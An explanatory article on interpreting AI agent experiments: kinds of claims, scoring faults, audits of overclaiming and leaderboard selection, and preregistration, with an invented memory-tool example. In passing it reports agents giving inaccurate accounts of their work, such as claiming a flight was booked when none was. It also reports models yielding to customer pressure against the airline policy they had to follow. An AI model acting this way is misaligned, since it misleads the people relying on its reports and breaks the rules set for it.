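# How researchers interpret AI agent experiments and revise their claims

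## What a report on an AI agent claims, and how a claim can change

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. It can search the web, run code, edit files or query a database, and the result of each action informs the next. Companies, universities and government institutes run experiments on agents to learn what they can do and where they fail. People use the results to decide which systems to release, fund and deploy.

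A report on an AI agent experiment consists largely of claims, which are statements the researchers want readers to believe based on evidence from the experiment. A claim often changes between the first look at the results and the published report. For example, the researchers may find a fault in the scoring, or they may soften a sentence after a reviewer objects to it. They correct some claims only after publication.

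### The parts of an agent experiment

A conventional test of a language model grades its answers to questions. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) defines an agentic test as one in which the system acts autonomously, uses tools and takes several actions in sequence. According to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, most of these tests include a benchmark, at least one model, a scaffold and an evaluation harness. The benchmark is a set of tasks with solutions. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The harness hosts the agent, records its calls and handles the grading.

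Names for the scaffold vary. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, calls it an "agent harness". The guide also points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the model and the scaffold together. The same model may therefore score differently in another scaffold.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The agent starts with its task instructions, its tools and any standing instructions to the model. The model then writes some text, often including its reasoning, calls a tool, and receives the result or an error message. This loop repeats until the agent submits its work or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. A grader then scores the submission by comparing it with a known answer, running software tests on it or asking another language model to judge it.

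The transcript is the full record of the run, including the model's text, its tool calls and their results. The transcript can differ from the outcome. For example, an agent can end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. Under Anthropic's definition, the outcome is what the database holds.

Model outputs vary from run to run, so researchers often repeat each task, and the success rate they report depends on how they count success. Anthropic calculates that an agent that solves a task three times in four has about a 42% chance of solving it in all of three runs. The same agent has about a 98% chance of solving it at least once in three runs.

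### Why the score is not enough

A single pass or fail may summarize thousands of actions. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes a bug. It may have understood the code, or it may have copied the fix from the project's stored history. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because the model may be weak or the scaffold may lack a tool the task needs.

Their main case is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which the agent plays an airline's customer-service representative and a second program plays the customer. They examined the transcripts of 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an official answer that conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. Each model's score was the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts. The average score was 20.8%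 on the full set, or roughly ten tasks out of 50, and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, or ten out of 25. The agents' behavior had not changed, and almost all of the rise comes from removing tasks that they had hardly ever solved in all five attempts.

The transcripts also revealed a difference between two agents with roughly equal scores. When the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give way. These results come from one benchmark, in which another group had already found faults, so it doesn't follow that half the tasks in every benchmark are broken. But they do show that a score can be a poor measure of what a reader wants to know.

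### An invented example

In an invented experiment, an agent attempts each of 50 tasks twice, once with a memory tool that lets it write notes and read them later, and once without the tool. Everything else stays the same.

| | Solved without the tool | Not solved without the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with the tool | 19 | 12 | 31 |
| Not solved with the tool | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 50 |

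The first draft of the report says: "Memory makes agents more capable."

On 33 of the 50 tasks, the agent got the same result with and without the tool. The comparison therefore depends on the other 17, where the agent did better with the tool on 12 and worse on 5. The agent tried each task only once in each condition, so nobody can tell whether the tool changed the result on any one task or whether a second try would have come out differently anyway.

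### Five kinds of claim

The researchers could write at least five kinds of sentence about this experiment, and each kind needs more support than the one above it.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in one run | "In one run with the tool, the agent read back a file path that it had noted earlier." | The transcript of that run |
| A success rate on the tested tasks | "With the tool, the agent solved 31 of the 50 tasks." | Sound tasks, a sound grader and a count that leaves out no runs |
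| A difference between conditions | "The agent solved seven more tasks with the tool than without it." | Conditions that differ only in the tool, and enough runs to tell the gap from chance |
| A generalization to other models or tasks | "Memory tools also help other models on other long tasks." | Models and tasks that represent the wider set |
| An explanation by cause or motive | "The tool helped because the agent no longer lost track of earlier results." | Tests that rule out rival explanations |

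This order is rough. Because the researchers added and removed the tool themselves, a larger version of this experiment could show that the tool raised the success rate on these tasks. That would already be a causal finding, though a narrow one, and it would not explain why the rate rose. The notes may have helped, or the instructions that came with the tool may have prompted the agent to plan, in which case an empty notebook would have worked as well.

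The claim "Memory makes agents more capable" goes several steps beyond the result. It gives no number, applies to every agent, and moves from solving tasks to being "capable", which covers much more than these 50 tasks.

Statisticians draw similar distinctions. In *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, Myint, Leek and Jager (2018) use a scale of six kinds of analysis. It runs from descriptive, which only summarizes the data, to causal and mechanistic, which concern what happens to one quantity when another changes. They also tested how easily readers place a study too high on this scale. Students in an online course read a short account of a study that had found a correlation between smoking and lung cancer. Some, chosen at random, also read a sentence that explained that smoke contains carcinogens but added no data from the study. In a group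 of 5,088 students, 31.8% of those who saw the explanation classed the study as causal, compared with 16.6% of the others.

A later run of the course gave much the same result. But both runs used a single quiz question, and smoking does cause cancer, which most students presumably knew. The researchers expect a smaller effect with a less familiar example. For agent experiments, the risk is greatest when researchers read transcripts and notice that successful runs share some habit, such as writing tests first. That is a correlation, even when there is a plausible explanation for it. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims from such patterns unless an experiment, or something close to one, tests the habit itself.

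Explanations by motive are harder still, because several may fit the same transcript. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper by much of the same team, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days each and $3,000 in credits for model use. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The team agrees that the agents settled early on an approach and did not start again when it failed, but its members disagree about why. Some see a lack of creativity, others poor judgment or "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agent stuck to an early conclusion. The paper reports the disagreement, which seems right for a study of five runs.

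### Four ways a claim changes

When a claim changes between drafts, the change affects the number it reports, its scope, its explanation or its stated certainty, and often more than one of these.

In a case from Anthropic, both the score and the explanation for it changed. The model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published results from code and data. A researcher looked into the failures and found that the grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that no agent could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Readers of the first score would have blamed the model for most of the failures, but the second score suggests that the test was at fault. Because the team changed the grading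 and the scaffold together, the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

Scope is the set of models, tasks and settings to which a claim applies. Replacing "agents" with "the agent we tested, on these 50 tasks" in the memory report would narrow the claim's scope without changing the number.

Researchers can make a claim less certain or narrow its scope by adding a hedge, which is a word or clause such as "may", "in our sample" or "we cannot rule out". "Memory may make agents more capable" is less certain than the first draft but just as broad. Some hedges are grounded. For example, "with one run per task in each condition" describes a real weakness of the memory experiment. But if researchers write that the tool "may have corrupted some runs" when no transcript, score or known fault suggests it, the hedge is ungrounded, and although it sounds careful, it is as unsupported as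 an exaggeration.

### New evidence and other reasons

Researchers change some claims because of new evidence, such as a further experiment, a bug in the grader, or a transcript that nobody had read. They change others for readers, reviewers or sponsors, without any new evidence. The study of research agents by Kirgis and colleagues contains both kinds of change. One agent tested a rival to its own method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the headline claim of its paper. Elsewhere, when AI reviewers criticized the soundness of the research, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but kept the weak experiments. One of the human reviewers, David Africa, found the finished paper "heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done". The study covers only two papers, both written by AI agents, so it doesn't show how common these changes are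 among human researchers.

A change to a claim is good if the new wording fits the evidence better than the old, regardless of who asked for it. A reviewer who asks for a change may have found a real bug. A change can also be good without new evidence. The memory experiment never supported a claim about all agents, so narrowing the claim from "agents" to one agent corrects the first draft.

A sponsor's influence is harder to trace because it may leave no written comments. Kirgis and colleagues name their funders and state that OpenAI supplied credits for testing one of its models. They add that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement of AI is imminent. These disclosures help readers decide where to look first for influence on the claims, but they don't show that any claim changed.

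### Changes before the first draft

Choices that never appear in any draft can also shape a claim. Researchers decide which tasks to include, which runs to throw out and which measure to report, and they could reasonably have decided otherwise. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 of them for psychology. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* sorts 29 of the 34 into five phases, from forming the hypothesis to reporting.

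Choosing which measure to report after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* illustrates this with researchers who try four measures when no real effect exists. If the measures are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Researchers who report only that one will seem to have a finding.

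Agent experiments require additional choices, such as the model, the wording of the prompt, the limit on retries and the rule for reading answers. A specification is one complete set of these choices. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency for an earlier number to influence a later estimate, under 2,430 specifications. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and reported that the finding holds across models. Vaccaro's concern applies most when trying another specification takes seconds and costs pennies. It applies less to runs that take six days and cost thousands of dollars, though researchers still choose the tasks and interpret the transcripts in those runs.

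Vaccaro also separates confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, from exploratory work, which finds patterns in data the researchers have already seen. (In the six-part scale of Myint and colleagues, "exploratory" instead means interpretation that stays within the sample.) Suppose the team behind the memory report notices afterwards that many of the 12 tasks solved only with the tool involve long documents. This finding is exploratory, and it is useful if they label it that way and test it on new tasks. If they write in the introduction that they had expected memory to help with long documents, they are HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). Kerr coined the term in *HARKing* (1998) for presenting a hypothesis drawn from the results as if it had come first. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* also counts silently dropping failed hypotheses as HARKing. A preregistration,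 which is a public, dated plan made before the runs, lets outsiders tell confirmatory work from exploratory work.

Researchers dispute how much damage HARKing does. *The Costs of HARKing* reviews the twelve possible harms that Kerr listed. It finds some misconceived, wrongly attributed to HARKing or short of evidence, and argues that for the others Kerr overlooked peer review and public access to data. Public access is a weaker defence for agent experiments than it looks. As Vaccaro points out, published code lets others repeat the specification that researchers kept, but it leaves out the ones they tried and dropped.

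## How much bias has been found in AI evaluation reports

Bias that is hard to see in a single report may show up across many. An audit applies one rule to hundreds or thousands of papers, or to every model on a leaderboard, and counts how often claims don't match the evidence. Bias here means a tendency to depart from the evidence in one direction, intentionally or not, so a literature that understates what AI can do is also biased.

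Four recent audits are relevant to AI evaluation, but they cover language models or machine learning in general, and none is about agents. Their percentages can't be combined into one rate of bias because they measure different things.

### Conclusions about "AI" as a class

The largest audit, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), concerns scope. It searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications, for work from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "GPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303 records. A DeepSeek language model screened the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that had tested at least one named language model on an applied task, for example in medicine, law or coding, and reported a number.

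The DeepSeek model also classified whether each abstract's conclusion was about the model tested ("GPT-4o mini failed at this diagnosis task") or about LLMs as a class ("LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis"). Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about the whole class (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

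That estimate corrects for the DeepSeek model's errors. The model flagged only about 42% of the abstracts. When the researchers checked its labels against a hand-coded sample of 231 papers, they found that it had missed about a quarter of the class-level conclusions and wrongly flagged about one in twenty of the others. They used these error rates to adjust the share upwards. The result agrees with the share in the hand-coded sample, which was 53.2%.

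The hand coding has its own weaknesses. The two researchers did it themselves, and where they disagreed, a language model applied their rules under the direction of one of them. The corrected share would have been 50.2% using one coder's labels alone and 58.6% using the other's, so it is fair to read the result as "about half" and give little weight to the decimal place.

A class-level conclusion isn't always an overclaim. The label doesn't depend on how many models a paper tested or how good they were, so a study of a dozen leading models counts the same as a study of one cheap model. The 52.5% is therefore the share of abstracts with broad wording, and it is unknown how many of those abstracts lack the evidence to support it.

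Gringras and Salahshoor also report a stricter measure, which covers fields where readers would expect a comparison with human performance. A paper fails it only if all of these hold:

- The best model it tested was at least 12 points behind the leading model on a capability index.
- It used a bare setup where a better one existed, or didn't report whether reasoning or tools were on.
- It drew a class-level conclusion and had no human comparison.

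Of 8,921 papers, 790 (8.9%) failed when the last condition required both a class-level conclusion and a missing human comparison. If either is enough, the rate rises to 36.8%. Because this change roughly quadruples the rate, anyone who quotes it should also give the definition.

### How far behind the tested models were

The capability index comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. It combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the score of the best model the paper tested from the score of the best model publicly available on the test date. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

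The calculation needs a test date, but only 877 of the 4,757 papers whose full text the researchers could process (18.4%) gave one. For the rest, the researchers assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. In their main analysis, they also assumed that "ChatGPT" without a version number meant GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. The median depends heavily on both assumptions.

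| Treatment of dates and model names | Median gap in index points |
|---|---|
| Tests 180 days before publication (the headline) | 10.45 |
| Tests on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Tests 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" means a model that fits the date of the test | 9.01 |
| No papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |
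| "ChatGPT" means the best model it offered at the time | 2.21 |

One possible reason the papers with stated dates show a gap only a third as large is that the assumed dates are too late. If teams typically ran their tests a year before publication, they were choosing from older models, and the median for the whole sample would be 3.83, close to the 3.52.

The papers with stated dates may also be unusual. They all come from the quarter of the sample with retrievable full text, which contains more papers from 2023 and 2024 than the rest. The median gap was 2.21 points for papers published in 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards. The audit can't separate these explanations.

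The headline figure of 10.45 therefore depends on an assumed date for about 94% of the papers behind it, and is best cited alongside the 3.52. The direction of the gap holds under every treatment, but this is weak evidence because each paper is compared with the best model available and can hardly come out ahead. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that their test for a gap above zero was almost certain to succeed. The widening of the gap is more informative. It grew by 4.07 points a year in the main analysis and by 1.83 to 6.03 points a year under the other assumed delays.

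The guess about "ChatGPT" affects the result less than it appears to from the table. Among papers with an unversioned "ChatGPT" as their main model, 189 named a specific OpenAI model somewhere in the full text. The guess had made the gap too large in 119 of these papers and too small in none. But when the researchers substituted the named models, the overall median stayed at 10.45. The opposite guess would also be wrong for many papers, since many researchers who wrote "ChatGPT" had used an older model than the newest one available.

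Gringras and Salahshoor also departed from their preregistered plan. They had committed to stop and revise their coding scheme if the two coders' agreement on each paper's main model fell below 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.681, but a faulty version of the check returned 0.896, so they continued. They later replaced the coders' judgment with a mechanical rule that chose the highest-scoring model in each paper, but never repeated the two-person check. They disclose all this. The median gap was between 10.45 and 14.01 under the other definitions of the main model that they tried on the full sample.

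### Claims that understate

Evaluation reports can also underclaim, an error that gets less attention than overclaiming, when they test an old model and draw conclusions about the whole class. If a cheap model without tools fails at a legal task, "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning" may understate what the best systems can do. Samuel Bowman warned language researchers about this habit in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), arguing that well-meant resistance to hype had led to false claims about the limits of current systems.

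Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered the hypothesis that papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the leaders than papers with positive conclusions had. The data didn't support it. After they adjusted for field and year, the models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the leaders, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further behind. The interval includes zero, so they couldn't reject the hypothesis of no difference. It also makes a large average difference in either direction unlikely.

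The results differed by subgroup. In journals, negative papers tested models 0.90 points further behind the leading models, as the hypothesis predicted, but on arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before peer review, they tested models 1.72 points closer. The researchers fitted the comparison 14 times without correcting for the number of attempts, so the subgroup results are weak evidence. The labels were also somewhat unreliable, since the DeepSeek model's agreement with the human coders on positive and negative conclusions fell just short of the preregistered minimum.

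This result is evidence against the suspicion that pessimistic researchers pick weak models, but it doesn't show that the literature is balanced. Suppose positive and negative papers all test models that are a year old. A newer model can probably still do the tasks the old one could, so the positive conclusions mostly remain true, while the negative ones are likely to go out of date. The literature can therefore understate what current models can do even if nobody chose a weak model to get a failure. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so how often this happens is unknown.

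### Scoring how strongly a claim is worded

Researchers can also name the right model but claim too much about it. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, built a system that compares the wording of a claim with the evidence in the same paper. They started from 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences, and used only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score.

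Eight language models annotated the papers. By majority vote, they picked out 10,641 sentences in the abstracts and introductions that stated the authors' own claims, then picked out the passages, figures and tables that supported each one. They also scored each claim from 0 for well stated to 1 for clearly overstated, once with only the paper's evidence and again with each peer review as added context. Adding the reviews raised the overstatement scores slightly, by 0.028 points on average. The team then trained smaller models to predict the scores and tested them against the average of the eight annotators' ratings.

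In one example, the team rewrote a paper's claim several times without changing the evidence. The paper was about how a training method changes embeddings, a model's internal representations of text. A version that said the authors "formally prove" that the embeddings converge at the origin scored 0.85, because the paper had experiments but no proof. A version that described a "consistent inward movement" scored 0.6, and one that said "our observations suggest" and called the movement one of several dynamics scored 0.1.

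The scores deserve only limited trust. Two people with PhD-level training checked only 30 claims, and their ratings agreed with the automatic scores at a level of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best trained model reached 0.578 on a similar measure when compared with the average of the annotators, which were also language models. Its typical error was 0.15, which is larger than the difference between many pairs of claims a reader might want to compare. Because this second test compares language models only with each other, it can't reveal blind spots they share.

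James and colleagues advise that a high score should prompt closer human review but not be grounds for rejection. The validation supports little more than this. Their work provides a way to score claims but doesn't estimate how many claims in the field are overstated.

The scale also doesn't measure understatement. Its lowest value, 0, means "well stated", so a claim much weaker than its evidence gets the same score as an accurate one. A team could therefore lower its abstract's score by adding hedges, whether or not the evidence called for them.

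### What a first place supports

Many papers' main claim is that a model is "state of the art" because it has the best average score on a benchmark. Oh (2026), in the paper *Position*, asks what else readers assume when they see that phrase. They may expect the lead to be large enough to matter, the model to win on most of the tasks, and the ranking to stay the same after small changes to the benchmark.

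Oh turned each of these expectations into a test and applied them to ten public leaderboards.

- **Size.** Divide the average difference between two models by the standard deviation of that difference across tasks. The comparison fails at 0.2 or below.
- **Consistency.** Count the share of tasks on which the higher-ranked model wins. The comparison fails at 60% or below.
- **Stability.** Find the smallest share of tasks whose removal would wipe out the lead. The comparison fails at 20% or below.

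A comparison is fragile if it fails at least one of the tests for size, consistency and stability. In the invented memory experiment, the agent did better with the memory tool on 12 of the 50 tasks, worse on 5 and the same on 33. The average difference is 0.14 and its standard deviation is about 0.57, which gives an effect size of 0.24, so the comparison narrowly passes the size test. It fails on consistency because the agent did better with the tool on only 24% of the tasks. It also fails on stability because removing 7 of those 12 tasks, or 14% of all the tasks, would erase the lead.

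The consistency result makes the tool look worse than it should, because Oh designed the tests for benchmarks that combine many datasets or subjects, where ties are rare. The tool won 71% of the 17 tasks where the results differed. The stability result is more useful because it shows that the seven-task lead depends on seven tasks.

Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models on eight leaderboards and among 14 models on the other two, for a total of 1,702 pairs. The share of fragile pairs ranged from 39% to 75% across leaderboards and works out to about 52% overall, which matches Oh's headline of "more than half". The highest rates came from time-series forecasting. The two language-model leaderboards were at the low end, with 39% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and 44% on LiveBench. These lower figures are more relevant to language models than the overall rate.

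Fragility was worst near the top of the ranking, where developers make most of their claims. On MMLU, it was higher among the ten best models than in larger groups that included weaker ones, and the top two models were only 0.08% apart. Using more tasks didn't help, as failure rates stayed about the same when Oh sampled as few as seven of MMLU's 57 subjects.

These rates describe rankings. Oh didn't check what developers wrote about each of the 1,702 pairs. A separate count found that the share of papers with "state-of-the-art" in their abstracts often exceeds 30% at major conferences. The case for a widespread mismatch combines the two findings and assumes that readers take the phrase to imply all three properties. Some surely do, but Oh didn't survey readers.

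### Scores that readers never see

The audits of papers and rankings start from published results, but bias can arise earlier, when researchers choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for its opponents' strength.

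The team combined several sources covering 2 million of these contests, with 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They found an unstated policy that let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. In a single month before Meta released Llama 4, they observed as many as 27 private Meta models on the site.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody alters a vote. If 27 versions are equally good and chance shifts each one's score with a standard deviation of σ, the best score will on average be about 2σ above the true value. A company that submits one version gets no such boost on average. In practice the versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. The rest is inflation due to luck, which shrinks as more votes come in. Singh and colleagues used simulations and submitted private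 versions of their own to show that selection raises scores.

Companies also received unequal amounts of data from the site. The team estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test using the same kind of prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training made the model better at pleasing Arena voters, but not necessarily better at anything else. The team worries that companies may be improving their rank without improving their models in general.

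Private testing weakens third-party leaderboards as an independent check on developers' claims about their own models, because the developer still decides which score the public sees. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one customers can use. Broad indexes can face a related problem. Gringras and Salahshoor quote Epoch's warning that developers "can optimize for high performance on certain benchmarks". Epoch partly counters this by running its own evaluations.

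Eight of the Chatbot Arena audit's 13 authors work at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard. The study began after the team noticed that visitors were seeing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. The authors disclose this and acknowledge that some of the problems may have built up gradually as the organizers made concessions to large providers. Their conflict of interest is a reason to check their estimates of each provider's share of the data, which they inferred from how often its models appeared.

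### From a measured gap to a motive

All four audits measure what people published or tested, but not why. Gringras and Salahshoor are the most careful about this. They note that authors might write about "AI" instead of a named model because they believe the model represents the class, are following the usual style of an abstract, or want attention. The audit can't show which of these reasons applies, or whether researchers tested older models because of cost, limited access or slow publication.

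Other audits draw conclusions that their data don't establish. Singh and colleagues describe "willful engagement" by a few providers and "systematic gaming". They show that the rules permitted selection and that some companies tested many versions. But a company might test 27 versions just to find its best product and still publish an inflated score, so the inflation doesn't prove intent. Oh blames pressure to publish, unconscious habits of interpretation and conferences that don't penalize exaggerated claims. These explanations are plausible, but the leaderboard data can't confirm any of them.

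Most readers can use the measured gap between a report's claims and its evidence without knowing the author's motive. If an abstract makes a claim about all language models based on a test of one, the fix is to name the model, whether the author was careless or ambitious. Motive matters more when readers have to decide whether to trust results they can't check.

### How far the findings apply to agents

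None of these studies focuses on agents. Chatbot Arena compares single answers, the leaderboards Oh studied include no agent benchmarks, and James and colleagues scored machine-learning papers on any topic. Gringras and Salahshoor come closest, because they recorded whether papers describe the tools and scaffold. Among papers that tested a model capable of using tools, only 5.6% reported in their full text whether the model had any tools. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model. That share was highest among papers on coding, at 2.4%.

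Missing settings matter more for agents because agents have more settings, and small losses compound. If nine settings each independently reduce an agent's performance by 5%, it keeps 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its performance. At 10% each, it keeps 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software. They start from a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimate that nine downgrades, such as less reasoning, a simpler scaffold and no tools, would lower it to 9.9%.

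That figure is an illustration rather than a measurement. Only three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on the benchmark, and each also involves a change of model. The researchers estimated the other six from the nearest public results. Still, the direction fits the CORE-Bench case, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher after repairs to the test and a change of scaffold. A poor setup can make an agent experiment badly understate a model's ability, and readers who don't know the setup can't tell.

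## Fixing the plan before the first run

Companies that test many versions of a model and publish the best score are choosing what to report after seeing the results. Researchers do the same on a smaller scale when they try several prompts and keep the one that worked. Researchers who preregister make these choices before the first run and file their plan on a site that dates it, such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted. They can still change the plan later, but readers can see what changed.

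### The cost of leaving the plan open

Suppose the memory tool in the invented experiment has no effect, and the team tests eight wordings of its instructions, each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

In practice the tests wouldn't be independent, because the same agent would attempt the same 50 tasks each time. The true chance would normally lie between 5% and 34%. The team could bring it back to 5% or less by testing each wording at a significance level of 0.05/8, or 0.625%. But readers can check for this correction only if they know how many wordings the team tried.

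Researchers can vary much more than eight wordings. Vaccaro lists 31 choices they can adjust in an agent experiment, from the model family to whether they mention their pilot studies. Some are easy to overlook, such as whether to clear the agent's memory between trials or how many steps to allow in each condition.

Her simulation of anchoring illustrates how much such choices can change a result. She combined nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. For each one, she calculated an anchoring index, which is 0 when the anchor has no effect, positive when the estimates move towards it and negative when they move away. Studies of people typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' results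 ranged from below 0 to above 1.0.

This range probably exaggerates the freedom that most researchers have. The simulation counts each of the five questions as a separate specification, whereas many researchers would average over several questions and get less extreme results. Some of the spread may also reflect real differences between models, since one may be prone to anchoring and another not. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. Even so, a reader who sees only one of these results can't tell where in the range it falls.

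### What to put in the plan

Vaccaro also proposes a template for registering agent experiments. A plan that follows it should let another team set up the same runs and should leave the researchers few choices to make once they have the results.

Researchers state the model's exact identifier in the plan, for example "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4". Because companies sometimes change a model without changing its name, researchers should also record the interface version and the date of access. If they downloaded the model, they record the file's hash, a code that identifies the exact file, and whether they reduced the model's numerical precision. They also fix settings such as temperature, which controls how much the outputs vary.

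Researchers copy the prompts into the plan word for word, including the system message and any worked examples, because small changes in wording or formatting can change what a model does. If the agent searches a collection of documents, they also name the collection and explain how the search filters and ranks results.

The plan should set the scaffold and its limits with the same care. Vaccaro warns that extra tokens, turns or tool calls can change an agent's strategy as well as its average score. In the memory experiment, writing and reading notes takes steps. If the team allows extra steps to compensate, a gain might come from those steps rather than the notes. Allowing extra steps and keeping the original limit are both defensible, so the team should choose between them before it knows which gives the better result.

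Researchers also have to decide whether to count refusals, crashes and unreadable answers as failures, drop them or try again. The choice can change the result considerably. Suppose 5 of the 19 unsolved runs with the memory tool ended in refusals, and no run without the tool did. If refusals count as failures, the agent solved 62% of the tasks with the tool and 48% without it. If the team drops them, the figure with the tool rises to 31 out of 45, or 69%, and the gap grows from 14 points to 21.

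For confirmatory analyses, the researchers specify in advance a primary outcome, a statistical test and a decision rule for what result would support the hypothesis. Instead of relying on statistical significance, a team can register that it will estimate a difference and report the interval around it, or set a minimum difference that it would consider useful. If a language model grades the answers, the researchers also specify the grader's version and prompt, and how they will handle grader refusals and disagreements between graders.

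Some researchers want to show that a result holds for several models or prompts. Vaccaro asks them to list every variant beforehand and report all of them afterwards. A study that commits to three models and reports all three provides much stronger evidence than one that tries six and reports only the three where the result held.

#### Pilots and staged plans

Most teams run pilots before they know enough to write a good plan. Vaccaro therefore asks for a pilot history that states how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts is often part of developing an experiment, but readers should know if the researchers chose the registered prompt because it gave the expected result.

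A plan can also have stages. In Vaccaro's example, researchers add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and switch to harder items from a reserve set if it is above 90%. Such rules are useful in agent experiments because researchers can't easily predict how hard a task will be for a new model, and tasks that the agent always solves or never solves can't reveal a difference. Researchers can still adapt the plan if they write the rule before they see the pilot data.

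Finally, researchers state that they haven't begun collecting data and say which outputs and code they will share. When a model runs on a company's servers, Vaccaro recommends keeping complete logs, because the company may change the model later. Researchers can also ask colleagues to forecast the result before the first run.

### A registration for the memory experiment

Here is a short registration that the team could have filed before its 100 runs. All the details are invented.

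| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the memory tool change the share of these 50 tasks that the agent solves? |
| Model | "model-x-2026-08-01", through the developer's interface, 1 to 5 September 2026, temperature 1.0 |
| Prompts | Full text in an attached file. The condition with the tool adds one paragraph that explains how to use it. |
| Scaffold and budget | Version 2.3 of our scaffold, with 100 steps and 60 minutes per run in both conditions. Reading or writing a note counts as a step. |
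| Tasks and runs | The 50 tasks in the attached list, one run per task in each condition, in random order |
| Refusals and retries | Refusals, time-outs and unreadable answers count as unsolved. If the server fails before the agent's first action, we repeat the run once and log it. |
| Primary outcome | Solved or unsolved, according to each task's software tests |
| Decision rule | An exact McNemar test, two-sided, at the 5% level. If the result is significant, we report that the tool changed the success rate on these tasks, and in which direction. If not, we report that the experiment didn't establish a difference. |
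| Pilot history | We tried eight wordings of the tool's instructions on ten other tasks and kept the one with the most solved tasks. |
| Staged rule | Before the main runs, the agent attempts ten further tasks without the tool. If it solves none, we raise the limit to 200 steps in both conditions. If it solves all ten, we use the harder reserve list. |
| Exploratory | Differences between types of task, and anything we notice in the transcripts |

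The McNemar test uses only the 17 tasks where the two conditions gave different results. If the tool makes no difference, each of these tasks is equally likely to favor either condition. The actual split was 12 to 5, and a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 14% of the time. For a split of 13 to 4, that probability would be 4.9%, just under the 5% threshold.

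The team would therefore have to follow its own rule and report that the experiment didn't establish a difference. Publishing "Memory makes agents more capable" would visibly depart from its plan. The tool may still help, because an experiment of this size can easily miss a real effect.

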